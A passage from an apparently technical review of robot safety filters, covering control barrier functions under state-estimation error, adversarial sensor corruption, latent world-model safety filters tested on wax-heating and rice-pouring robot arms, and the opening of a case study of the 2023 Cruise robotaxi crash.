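*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) takes the same approach with reachability analysis. Before the robot starts, the software computes a function V on a grid of states, with V ≥ 0 exactly where the robot can still stay safe. While the robot is running, the filter computes the set of states it could be in and checks whether the nominal command would keep V non-negative from all of them, under every allowed disturbance. If not, the filter sends the command with the best worst-case outcome.

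The proof covers even some moments when no command passes the check for every possible state. Suppose a vehicle's only command is its steering angle, and steering right makes every doubtful state safer. The filter then steers as far right as it can. Some steering angle would be safe for the true state, because the vehicle was safe until now, and steering fully right is at least as safe. This argument requires a single command variable and one direction that helps in all the doubtful states.

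### Left or right of a post

When the robot is heading for a wall, braking harder makes it safer wherever it is, but when it must go round a post, the safe way to turn depends on its position.

A velocity-controlled robot is approaching a post of radius 0.25 metres whose centre is 0.5 metres ahead. The barrier function h is the squared distance from the robot to the post's centre minus 0.25², with γ = 1 per second. The robot may be up to 0.3 metres to the left or right of the line through the centre. If it were certainly 0.3 metres to the left, it could move left at 0.5 metres per second while moving forwards at up to 0.58. But if it is 0.3 metres to the right, moving left carries it across the front of the post, and at that sideways speed it would have to back away slightly. A set-based filter has to allow for both positions, so it forbids any forward motion while the robot moves left or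 right at 0.5 metres per second. If the robot doesn't move sideways, it may move forwards at up to 0.19 metres per second, and this limit falls to zero as it reaches the post.

A filter that evaluates the condition only at the estimated state treats the robot as being on one side of the post and lets it pass on that side. If the margin is too small to cover the actual error in the estimate, the robot hits the post.

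Rober and colleagues describe these as the characteristic failures of the two approaches and propose a compromise. Their filter takes the worst case for the part of the inequality that does not involve the command, and uses the estimate for the part that does:

min over possible states s of [L_f h(s) + α(h(s))] + L_g h(x̂)u ≥ 0.

The filter then steers according to the estimate alone and uses the uncertainty to set the clearance. Since the estimate may be on the wrong side, a command that satisfies this inequality may still be unsafe. But once the filter has chosen a command, it can calculate how much worse the command's effect on h might be in any other possible state. If the inequality has enough slack to cover the difference, the command is safe for every state within the error bound. Otherwise, the command may still be safe, but the calculation doesn't prove it.

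Their second filter replaces the search for the worst case with a neural network. The network first learns to imitate the search and then trains on simulated runs, with penalties for collisions and for needless changes to the nominal command. This makes the filter faster and less cautious but removes even the after-the-fact check. Nothing guarantees that the network's margin is large enough in situations unlike those in training.

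### A thousand simulated flights and twenty real walks

Rober and colleagues compared the filters on a simulated quadrotor (12 state variables) that had to fly past an obstacle to a goal. They ran 1,000 flights per filter at each error level, each with a constant, randomly chosen error in the state estimate. The table gives the percentage of flights that ended unsafely at two settings of the error parameter, and the computing time per step.

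| Filter | Unsafe, error 0.1 | Unsafe, error 0.3 | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81.9% | 0.01 ms |
| Plain CBF | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0.47 ms |
| Robust CBF, both constants 0.2 | 0% | 15.5% | 0.51 ms |
| Robust CBF, both constants 1 | 0% | 3.8% | 0.59 ms |
| Robust CBF, constants adapted in flight | 0% | 15.7% | 0.54 ms |
| Duality-based | 0% | 0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case for the uncommanded part | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
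| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The unfiltered quadrotor did better with the larger error, probably because the wrong position estimate happened to send some flights past the obstacle. The robust CBFs stopped every unsafe flight at the lower error level, but not at the higher one.

The two new filters and the duality-based filter had no unsafe flights at either level. Rober and colleagues call the duality-based filter overly conservative, but on the quadrotor it was only about a tenth of a second slower to the goal. However, 2 to 3% of its flights ran out of time. Computing time was a more serious drawback there, since 45 milliseconds per step allows only about 22 commands a second.

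The difficulty at the post was clearer in a simpler simulation, in which a robot with inertia moved in a plane towards an obstacle of radius 0.25 metres. Once the estimate contained errors, the duality-based filter slowed the robot considerably. GUARDIAN often failed to get the robot past the obstacle within the 20-second limit and also allowed collisions, because no single steering direction suited every possible state and GUARDIAN's proof no longer applied.

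None of the 1,000 flights was unsafe, so the true rate of unsafe flights is probably below 0.3% for errors of this kind. The restriction to this kind of error matters most for the learned filter, which was trained on constant errors drawn the same way as those in the planar test.

In the hardware test, a Go2 robot had to walk to a goal past two obstacles. A motion-capture system measured the obstacles' positions relative to the robot at the start. After that, the robot relied on its drifting odometry, and the researchers also shifted its estimated position 15 centimetres to the right. They tested each filter in ten runs from evenly spaced starting points. They counted a collision when the robot's centre entered a zone around an obstacle that was sized to allow for the robot's body.

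With the plain CBF, 7 of the 10 runs were safe. The robot hit the first obstacle once and the second twice. With the learned margin, all 10 were safe.

Ten runs each are too few to show statistically that the two filters differ. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, gives a p-value of about 0.21, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The same proportions in twenty runs each would have given about 0.02. Ten runs without a collision are also compatible with a true collision rate of around one in four.

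The recorded paths are better evidence than the count because they show how the collisions happened. In a run from the left, the shifted estimate placed the robot on the far side of the first obstacle, so the filter corrected its path too little. In a run from the right, the robot had walked further than its odometry showed and reached the second obstacle too early. The learned filter kept the estimated position further from the second obstacle than from the first, which is consistent with drift building up as the robot walks.

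It could do this because the researchers had set its error bound to cover both the shift they introduced and the drift they measured in earlier trials. The experiment shows that a filter with a suitable bound can compensate for errors that make a plain CBF fail, but it did not test drift worse than in those trials.

### Deliberately falsified readings

Unlike drift, an attacker can deliberately choose the worst possible error. The number of corrupted sensors a filter can tolerate depends first on whether the remaining ones still determine the state. Suppose n rangefinders measure the distance to the wall without noise, and an attacker can make up to s of them give any reading. If n is at least 2s + 1, the filter can recover the true distance, because at least s + 1 uncorrupted sensors give it and at most s sensors can agree on a false one. Three rangefinders are enough to tolerate one corrupted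 sensor, and five are enough to tolerate two. If there are only two rangefinders and one may be corrupted, readings of 0.9 and 2.7 metres leave both distances possible.

On most robots, each sensor measures only part of the state. If an attacker can corrupt up to s sensors of a linear system without noise, recovering the state requires that the readings over time still determine it after any 2s sensors are removed. Otherwise, two different states can produce the same readings on the remaining sensors. The attacker can then make the removed sensors match too, by corrupting one half of them in the first state or the other half in the second, and no software can tell the two states apart.

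A robot can sometimes avoid a collision without recovering its exact state. If it has two rangefinders and at most one is corrupted, the true distance must be one of the two readings, so a set-based filter can brake for the shorter one. When the only obstacle is a single wall, one uncorrupted rangefinder is enough, however many others an attacker controls. The attacker can still immobilise the robot by sending a reading of zero. If a cart is approaching from behind, one possible state may require the robot to brake and the other may require it to keep moving, so no single command is safe for both.

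These counts hold only if the designer's limit on s is right and the sensors do not share a weakness. Three cameras whose images go through the same neural network may count as one, because the same misleading pattern could fool all three. Uncorrupted readings from real sensors also differ slightly, so an attacker can hide a shift that stays within the normal noise. *GUARDIAN* notes that two earlier papers used CBFs to defend linear systems against false sensor signals.

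*GUARDIAN* considers an attacker who can alter all the sensor data, but each value only slightly. In its simulated example, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second while a neural network estimates its position on the runway from 8-by-16-pixel images. The attacker knows the network and can change each pixel value by up to 0.021. Without a filter, these changes steered the aircraft off the runway.

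Neural network verification software can calculate guaranteed limits on how far any change of that size could move the network's output. The filter adds the network's ordinary error to these limits to get the set of possible states. Along one stretch of the runway, this set extended past the edge, and the filter commanded the sharpest possible right turn. The aircraft stayed on the runway, as did all 100,000 simulated paths that were consistent with the images. With a very small image, each step took about 0.03 seconds on an ordinary computer.

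A second example shows that the damage from a given attack depends on where the robot is. The robot estimates its position from its distances to four landmarks. If most of the landmarks lie along a diagonal, the distances give little information about movement across it, so small false changes in them shift the estimate much further in that direction. The calculated limits widened in such places, so the filter kept the robot further from the boundary. A single fixed margin would have been too small in some places or needlessly large in others.

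The guarantee holds only for attacks up to the assumed strength. It does not cover a sticker on the runway that completely changes a few pixels, even if the average pixel hardly changes.

### Where error bounds come from

Every guarantee described here depends on the estimation error staying within its assumed bound. The measurement-robust filter includes the bound in its inequality, the set-based filters use it to define the possible states, and the robust CBF needs it to establish what its constants achieve. If the bound is 0.4 metres and the error is 0.6, these proofs do not guarantee the robot's safety any more than the plain CBF's proof did.

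The most direct way to bound the error is to compare the estimate with a better measurement. The 0.4 metres for the Segway and the 18% for the Go2 both came from tests with motion-capture cameras. The largest error in a series of tests is a valid bound for those tests, but a different floor, worn feet or poor light can produce a larger error. Cosner and colleagues also drove the Segway outdoors, where they had no motion capture, so they treated the position from the wheel encoders as the true position. The encoders had closely matched motion capture in short trials.

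An observer, the algorithm that computes the state estimate, can supply its own bound on the error. Some observers start with the set of all states the robot could be in, move this set forward in time using the dynamics model, and discard the states that contradict the next sensor reading. The remaining set is certain to contain the true state if the model's errors and the sensor noise stay within assumed limits, so the designer has to justify those limits instead of the bound itself.

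For a learned estimator, Dean and colleagues relate the error to the training data. Their model limits the error at a state x to

Lr + σ/√N,

where N is the number of training examples within a distance r of x, L describes how much the error can grow over that distance, and σ how noisy the training labels are. Four times as many examples nearby halve the second term. A designer can turn this round and work out how many examples each region needs, with more where the filter tolerates less error. Dean and colleagues can justify the formula, with high probability, for one class of regression methods. They point out that research on machine learning usually studies the average error, while a safety guarantee needs a limit at every point.

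In their own simulation, a learned model trained on 800 camera images estimated the position and lean of a Segway from such images. The robust filter kept the Segway in the safe set and the plain filter did not. However, the robust filter assumed an error of at most 0.2, and the largest error along its path was 0.201, so the theorem did not strictly cover the run.

Neural network verification proves a limit on how far the output can move when the input changes, but it does not show that the output was right for the original image. *GUARDIAN* therefore adds a separate allowance for the network's ordinary error, which the designer determines by calibration after training. That part of the bound again depends on how well the calibration images represent the place where the robot will work.

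Other numbers in the inequalities need the same scrutiny. Both Segway studies estimated some of the rates of change K from sampled states, so they would have missed a steeper slope between two samples. In one example, Tan and colleagues fitted an ellipse around 1,000 sampled states, but a possible state that they didn't sample could lie outside it.

While the robot is running, a second, independent measurement can sometimes reveal that the estimate's error bound has failed, which the estimate alone cannot show. If both bounds hold, two estimates of the same distance can differ by at most the sum of their bounds. Suppose the odometry gives 2.7 metres to the wall with a bound of 0.3, and a rangefinder gives 0.9 with a bound of 0.05. The estimates differ by 1.8 metres, more than the 0.35 metres the bounds allow, so at least one bound is wrong and it is reasonable for the filter to brake for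 the shorter distance. Agreement between the estimates is much weaker evidence that the bounds hold, because both estimates can be wrong in the same direction.

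## A robot arm heating wax and pouring rice: hazards the sensors do not show

The walking robot's odometry gave a wrong position, but the filter's state included position, so the designer could bound the error and add a margin. A filter that learns its state from camera images may have no variable for the quantity that decides whether the robot is safe, such as the temperature of a pan. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested such filters on a robot arm that had to heat wax without overheating it and tilt an opaque bottle without spilling rice. Their wax filter uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the standard way to compute a safe set in advance.

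### The worst margin still attainable

The method starts from a margin function, which is negative in the failure set and positive outside it. For wax that must not exceed 72 °C, the margin can be 72 minus the temperature. The value of a state is the lowest margin the robot will meet from then on if it acts so as to keep that lowest margin as high as possible:

V(s) = max over control policies of (min over all future times of the margin).

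If the value is negative, the robot will end up in the failure set whatever it does. The states with a value of zero or more form the largest safe set. When distance is the margin for the corridor robot, the value during an approach is that distance minus the braking distance. This is the same function as the barrier built from a braking manoeuvre. Hsu and colleagues note that a value function is a valid CBF wherever it is smooth.

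Nobody can try out every future policy, but a recursion reduces the problem to one step at a time. Suppose action a takes the robot from state z, where the margin is r, to state z′. Then

Q(z, a) = min{r, max over a′ of Q(z′, a′)}.

The lowest margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the lowest margin after the next step, if the robot then chooses its best action a′. The value V(z) is the maximum of Q(z, a) over all actions a.

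Suppose a pan of wax warms by 3 °C per step on a hotplate. If the arm lifts it, the hot pan still warms the wax by 2 °C in that step, and then the wax cools. At 69 °C, lifting the pan makes the wax peak at 71 °C, so Q is min{3, 1} = 1. Holding brings the wax to 72 °C, which is still within the limit, but the wax will then reach 74 °C even if the arm lifts the pan, so Q is min{3, −2} = −2. One step earlier, at 66 °C, holding leads to the 69 °C state, so Q is min{6, max(1, −2)} = 1. Going back another step gives the first row of the table.

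| Temperature | Margin r | Q for lifting | Q for holding | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 °C | 9 | 7 | 4 | lets the arm hold |
| 66 °C | 6 | 4 | 1 | lets the arm hold |
| 69 °C | 3 | 1 | −2 | lifts the pan |

The last column shows a switching filter, which engineers call a least-restrictive filter. It lets the nominal controller act until the value of its action nears zero, then substitutes the action with the highest Q. In practice, engineers switch at a small positive threshold ε instead of zero to allow for errors.

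To account for disturbances, the designer imagines an opponent who chooses the worst disturbance after each command. The recursion then describes a game of pursuit and evasion. Rufus Isaacs, who studied such games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s, showed that the question of whether the pursuer catches the evader can be replaced by a number, the closest distance between them. The value function likewise replaces the question of whether the robot stays safe with a number.

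### From a grid of states to camera images

The exact method stores a value for every point on a grid of states and repeats the recursion until the values stop changing. With 50 grid points per variable, two state variables need 2,500 values and six need about 16 billion. This growth limits exact grid methods to about five or six variables.

Neural networks can raise this limit further. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses the fact that the value can never exceed the current margin. Its networks learn only how much to subtract from the distance to an obstacle, so even a badly trained network never classifies the space occupied by a known obstacle as safe. One of its methods handles systems with up to 13 state variables. But someone still has to choose these variables, and nobody can usefully list them for an open bag of sweets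 that must not spill.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore let a world model supply the state. Its encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and its transition model predicts how the latent state changes under the robot's actions. They build the filter, which they call a latent safety filter, in three stages:

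1. They train the world model on recorded images and actions, including successes, failures and random movements.
2. They label images as safe or failed and train a classifier on the corresponding latent states. Its output serves as the margin.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm starts from recorded images, tries out actions inside the world model and adjusts one network for Q and another for the best action until the recursion roughly holds.

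In one task the latent state has 544 numbers, far too many for a grid. The learned filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation. When people controlled a real arm remotely, the filter kept them from spilling an open bag of sweets. Later filters, such as the one in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), take the constraint as a written instruction.

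Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfect solution of the recursion would assure safety only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. The filter avoids failures as the latent state represents them.

### Wax that looks the same at different temperatures

In the wax experiment, a Franka Research 3 arm with a colour camera and an infrared camera on its wrist held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The nominal controller kept the pan there, so the filter had to lift it in time. Kim and colleagues recorded 180 remote-controlled lifts and used the infrared images to label every moment when the wax was above 72 °C as a failure. They then trained two filters, one with both kinds of image and one with colour images only.

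The robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials when its filter used both cameras, but failed to lift it in 17 of 20 when the filter used only the colour camera. Kim and colleagues attribute the failures to what they call an estimation gap, meaning that the current observations do not show whether the robot is violating the constraint. Part of the wax has often visibly melted by the time it reaches 72 °C, but this is only a rough guide to its temperature.

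The colour-only filter did intervene, on average while the wax was still well below the limit, but its learned backup policy then left the pan on the hotplate. A robot that detects danger also needs a model of which action reduces it, and tests suggest the backup policy failed because the colour-only world model got this wrong. When Kim and colleagues gave that model a recorded lift that had ended safely, it predicted a failure. Over all test sequences, it wrongly predicted a failure in 14.9%, against 0.4% for the model with both cameras.

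In a simulated version, a vehicle starts in a hot region and must leave before it overheats. Colour images show burn marks only after it has left. A policy learned with infrared images accelerates out of the region, but one learned with colour images alone stays inside, where the vehicle overheats and no image ever shows a failure. The recursion is working correctly, because staying in the heat maximises the classifier's margin.

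### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle above a plate. The bottle was empty in half of the 650 training runs. A camera could detect spilled rice, and a touch sensor on one finger partly indicated whether the bottle was full. More than five grains counted as a spill.

The filter for this task uses model-predictive shielding, which needs no value function. This method usually simulates the proposed command followed by the backup manoeuvre, as in the corridor robot's check. Kim and colleagues instead simulate the nominal controller's next 16 actions in the world model. If the highest predicted probability of a spill stays below a threshold, the arm carries out the first eight actions and the filter checks again. Otherwise the arm stops moving. This version assumes that stopping is safe and does not check whether stopping will still prevent a spill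 after the accepted actions.

To examine the predictions themselves, Kim and colleagues first switched off the filter and let the arm spill a full bottle 50 times. The camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the motions that caused a spill. The model with touch made this mistake once. Kim and colleagues call the camera-only model's problem a prediction gap, meaning that the robot can recognise a failure once it has happened, when the camera shows rice on the plate, but cannot reliably predict it while there is still time to stop.

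### Measuring what an image reveals

Kim and colleagues propose a test for each gap that a designer can run before deployment. For estimation gaps, they measure the mutual information between the observation X and the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the image, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing the difference, H(Y) − H(Y | X), by H(Y) gives 0 if the image provides no information about the label and 1 if it fully determines the label.

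Accuracy can hide how much more one sensor reveals about safety than another. If one image in ten is unsafe, a program that labels every image safe is right 90% of the time, but its labels give no information about which images are unsafe. In the wax task, simple classifiers were 87% accurate with colour images and 97% accurate with infrared images. The gap is much larger on the information measure, which was 0.221 for colour and 0.801 for infrared.

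The remaining uncertainty is hard to calculate directly, so the paper estimates it from how well the classifier's probabilities fit new data. A weak classifier makes the score too low, so a score of 0.221 does not prove that the images lack the information, especially as the wax evaluation used only four recorded runs. The failed lifts are stronger evidence. The test also needs correct safety labels, which here came from the infrared camera. Someone must suspect that temperature matters, and measure it, before the test can show that a colour camera misses it.

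In the rice task, colour images scored 0.962, because spilled grains are easy to see. Kim and colleagues use a second test to measure the prediction gap. They give the world model three steps of a recorded run, have it predict the next 16 without further images, and compare the predicted outcome with the real one. The two rice models performed almost equally well overall, but when they disagreed, the model with touch was right about 75% of the time. Most test sequences were easy for both models, so the average score almost hid the weakness that caused the spills.

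### Two remedies and what they cost

Kim and colleagues tested whether the robot needs the missing sensor in operation or whether using it during training could be enough. For the wax, they trained a third world model that receives only colour images but must reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image. With this model, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

The colour images were no more informative than before, with an information score of 0.15. The model had learned from the infrared images that lifting the pan reduces the risk, but it still could not determine when to lift it. The brightness of the wax in the infrared image, for which 0.75 marks the limit, averaged 0.695 (standard deviation 0.073) when the filter with both cameras intervened and 0.522 (standard deviation 0.208) when the new filter did. The new filter usually lifted the pan much too early, at widely varying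 temperatures. In a real kitchen, food might never reach the temperature it needs.

For the rice, the researchers kept the world model and used conformal calibration to change the threshold. For each of the 50 recorded spills, they noted the highest spill probability the model had predicted. They wanted the filter to accept at most 12% of motions that cause a spill, so they set the threshold at the sixth lowest of these 50 predictions. If the next spill comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its prediction is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls below the threshold is therefore at most 6/51, or 11.8%.

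This works for any model, but a poor model needs a very low threshold. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the camera-only model. Kim and colleagues then ran each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

| Filter | Full bottle: rice spilled | Empty bottle: pouring motion completed |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

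Both filters allowed about as many spills as intended. To do so, the camera-only filter also blocked 82% of the harmless motions with an empty bottle. It treated the two bottles almost alike. A filter that allowed a random 12% of motions, without using the camera, would satisfy the same bound.

A rate of 12% is also high for anything worse than spilled rice. With n recorded failures, the method cannot guarantee a rate below 1/(n + 1), so a limit of one in a thousand requires 999 failures. Engineers can record that many rice spills, but not that many burns to people. The guarantee no longer holds if the robot switches to a different bottle, because the new spills may not resemble the recorded ones.

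### Two situations, one observation

Both experiments illustrate a general limit. A filter's output depends only on the observations it has received and the command proposed to it, so if these are the same in two situations, the filter responds the same way in both. If no command is safe in both, the filter must fail in at least one. This is true even if it chooses at random. Every command fails in at least one of the situations, so the two failure probabilities add up to at least 1, and one of them is at least 50%.

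In the previous section's example of this kind, corrupted rangefinders left two possible positions, and the robot had to brake in one but keep moving in the other. The wax and rice tasks are easier because lifting the pan is safe at any temperature, and keeping the bottle upright is safe whether or not it is full. A safe rule therefore exists even for a robot with only a colour camera, and both remedies bring the robot closer to it, though they leave more of the task undone. Suppose the wax must also stay above 60 °C, or it will set. The arm must then lift the pan at once if the wax is at 71 °C, but leave it on the hotplate at 61 °C. If the wax looks the same at both temperatures, no training method or threshold can make a colour-only filter safe.

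The argument depends on the whole history of observations, so the robot can get around it by acting in a way that makes the histories differ. An arm that measures the load on its joints could lift the bottle first to weigh it. Hsu and colleagues describe how to include this in the theory by replacing the state with an information state, which contains everything the robot has learned so far. A filter could then treat "full or empty, not yet known" as a state of its own, but the designer must still have considered that the bottle might be full. Kim and colleagues likewise distinguish known unknowns, which a conventional state estimator can track, from unknown unknowns, which a learned latent state may be unable to represent.

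Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, show that such a hazard can also escape every check on the world model. Their example has a visible quantity x₁, which the encoder keeps, and a hidden quantity x₂, which it discards. The command is zero, and x₁ stays at 0. The true safety margin is

h = 1 − x₁ − x₂,

with the factor in front of x₂ set to 1 for simplicity. Left alone, x₂ grows exponentially, say at a rate of 1 per second. If x₂ starts at exactly 0, the margin stays at 1 for ever. If it starts at 0.01, the margin reaches zero after 4.6 seconds and keeps falling. The latent state is 0 throughout in both cases, and the world model's predictions of it are perfectly accurate. Any alarm that depends only on the latent state and the commands goes off in both cases or in neither.

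If x₂ shrinks by itself or its harm is limited, the designer can calculate how much the true margin varies among states with the same latent state, and add that much to the filter's safety margin. Mootz and colleagues call this quantity the fibre defect. If wax that looks the same can be up to 8 °C hotter than the filter's estimate, the filter has to keep that estimate at least 8 °C below the limit. A second margin covers errors in the world model's predictions. Mootz and colleagues point out that mutual information does not distinguish a hidden quantity that shrinks from one that grows, although only the first kind always permits a finite margin. However, calculating the fibre defect requires the true state, which a robot with only a camera does not have.

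### Correcting a motion without stopping it

The drawbacks of both remedies come in large part from what happens after the filter rejects an action. A least-restrictive filter hands control to a policy that optimizes only for safety, and the task may never resume. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) replaces this switch with a smoother correction. Its filter accepts an action if its Q is at least a fixed fraction of the best Q available, for example 85%, then picks the acceptable action closest to the nominal command.

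This requires a Q that distinguishes slightly risky actions from very risky ones, which the usual training does not produce. A classifier's output jumps at the edge of the failure set and is nearly constant elsewhere, so almost all actions look equally good until just before failure. Nakamura and colleagues prove that, for a perfectly known system with sufficiently smooth dynamics, the steepness of the value function is at most proportional to that of the margin. They therefore penalise steep changes in the margin during training. They also train Q on actions from both the nominal controller and the cautious backup policy, because the filter later has to evaluate the nominal controller's actions.

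In a test of the two filters, a real robot arm had to lift an open bag of sweets, with 60 trials for each filter. Without a filter, the arm spilled the sweets in 62% of trials and succeeded in 38%. The switching filter prevented every spill, but the arm stalled in 62% of trials and again succeeded in only 38%. The smooth filter also prevented every spill, and the arm succeeded in 80% of trials. Zero spills in 60 trials is compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5%.

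The method assumes that the camera image shows whether a failure has occurred. This is true for spilled sweets but not for hot wax. Smoother corrections could have made a colour-only filter less disruptive, but it still would not have detected the wax's temperature.

### Errors that later images reveal

A world model can also be wrong about things the camera does see, and the next image then shows the error. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use these errors to make the filter more cautious. At each step, they measure the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder computes from the new image. They use recent errors to calculate a radius around the next prediction. The filter then searches within that radius for the latent state with the lowest value and bases its decision on that state.

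The radius is set by adaptive conformal inference, which updates it while the robot runs. Cao and Bansal set a target of 20% for the share of steps in which the error exceeds the radius. Each such miss lowers an internal parameter by 0.04, which enlarges the radius, and each step without a miss raises the parameter by 0.01, which lets the radius shrink. These adjustments balance when the miss rate is 20%. A fixed upper limit on the radius, calibrated on earlier runs, keeps the search close to the prediction.

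In one simulation, a car drove into a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. An earlier method, which judges uncertainty by how much several trained networks disagree, let the car crash because the networks all made similar wrong predictions. The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and Cao and Bansal's new filter kept it from crashing. They also made 480 runs on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When they fed the filters outdated images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best earlier method.

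The coverage theorem guarantees much less than these results show. With the settings for the real arm, it guarantees with 75% probability that the prediction error exceeds the radius in at most 45% of steps, plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. In a run of 100 steps, that term adds 17 percentage points. The theorem covers prediction errors, not collisions or spills, and Cao and Bansal state that their method has no formal safety guarantee.

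It would not close either of Kim and colleagues' gaps. If the wax looks the same as it heats up and the model predicts no visible change, the prediction error is zero. With the rice, the error appears only when the first grains leave the bottle. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) prepares for errors by training the filter against disturbances added to the model's predictions. But these disturbances, too, change only quantities that the latent state already represents.

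### What the encoder discards

Sometimes the camera records the hazard but the encoder drops it. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) propose a measure of how many safe actions a filter must then reject. They sort recorded actions into cells with similar latent states and similar commands. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per cell can reject the unsafe action only by rejecting all ten. Their measure, the overlap, is the share of all safe actions that lie in such mixed cells. They prove that this is the smallest share of safe actions such a filter can reject while rejecting every recorded unsafe action.

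They compared three designs in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a randomly placed block. The first uses the latent state of an ordinary world model. The second adds safety labels to the world model's training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the safety labels. Only the filter uses this encoder. To build the filters, they trained a classifier on each design's latent state and calibrated it to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

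| Latent state used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions rejected | Unsafe actions accepted when the block is the hazard | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball reached 72% of the reachable goals but hit the block or a wall in almost half of all runs. With the filter that used a separate encoder, it reached as many goals and had far fewer collisions. It hit a wall in 6% of runs, slightly more often than with the other two filters, which often stopped the ball before it reached a goal.

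An overall error rate can hide failures on one hazard, as the column on the block shows. All three filters accepted about 2% of unsafe actions overall, which was the calibration target. But the filter on the ordinary latent state accepted 15% of the unsafe actions in which the block was the hazard. It could not detect the block, but it recognised the walls well enough to meet the overall target. The filters were also tested on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the ordinary latent state never judged the action correctly in both scenes of a pair, while the filter with the separate encoder did so for 86% of pairs.

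These numbers come from a single simulated environment. The calibration used recorded random actions, so its bound may not hold for the planner that steered the ball towards the goal. The bound also applies to one action at a time, so the risk can add up over a long run. The results are still a good reason to train a separate encoder when the images contain the hazard. But that encoder uses the same camera images, so it cannot recover a temperature they do not show.

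## A robotaxi and an airliner: protective manoeuvres based on wrong information

When the wax filter lifted the pan too early, the only result was an unfinished task. Other protective manoeuvres are safe only in the situation their designers had in mind and can injure people in other situations. This happened with a robotaxi in San Francisco in 2023 and with an airliner off Western Australia in 2008. There is no evidence that either vehicle used a control barrier function or a predictive safety filter, but both had the same basic parts: a monitor, a rule for intervening and a backup manoeuvre.

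### Nine seconds in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light next to a human-driven Nissan. When the light turned green, both cars drove across the junction towards a crosswalk on the far side. A pedestrian entered the crosswalk against her signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.

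The most detailed account comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed the analysis with California's utilities regulator, along with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) cautions that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that much of it is blacked out. In the table, time zero is when the Cruise car first touched the pedestrian.

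| Time (s) | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk | |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is 21.5 feet from where it will hit her | 18.4 mph |
| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time | |
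| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper touches her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car starts to move again, with her underneath | |
| 3.8 | The traction control system reacts to her body resisting the motion | |
| 5.8 | A check on the wheel speeds triggers a stop | |
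| 8.8 | The car comes to rest about 20 feet further on | 0 |

The car braked too late to avoid her. Exponent calculates that a braking request 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in the lane, would have stopped the car in time. The actual request came about half a second later. Exponent also concludes that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. This is hard to reconcile with its calculation, because the impact happened more than two seconds before the last moment when a braking request would have worked. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues from the same calculation that the car could physically have stopped in time.

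The software was also tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and 4.8 seconds before contact their predicted paths were already consistent with a collision. But the planning software checked only whether either would cross the car's own path, not whether they might hit each other. Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the collision either.

### Why the car pulled over

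The car's behaviour after it stopped is more relevant to safety filters. Cruise's software had a separate subsystem that detected collisions and chose a response based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car was supposed to stay where it was after a severe collision and pull over out of traffic after any other.

The software wrongly recorded a side collision because it inferred the location of the impact from the pedestrian's last tracked positions before contact. By then she was lying so close to the front of the car that the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car. It had also stopped recognising her as a pedestrian, but this made no difference because it treated everything that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person.

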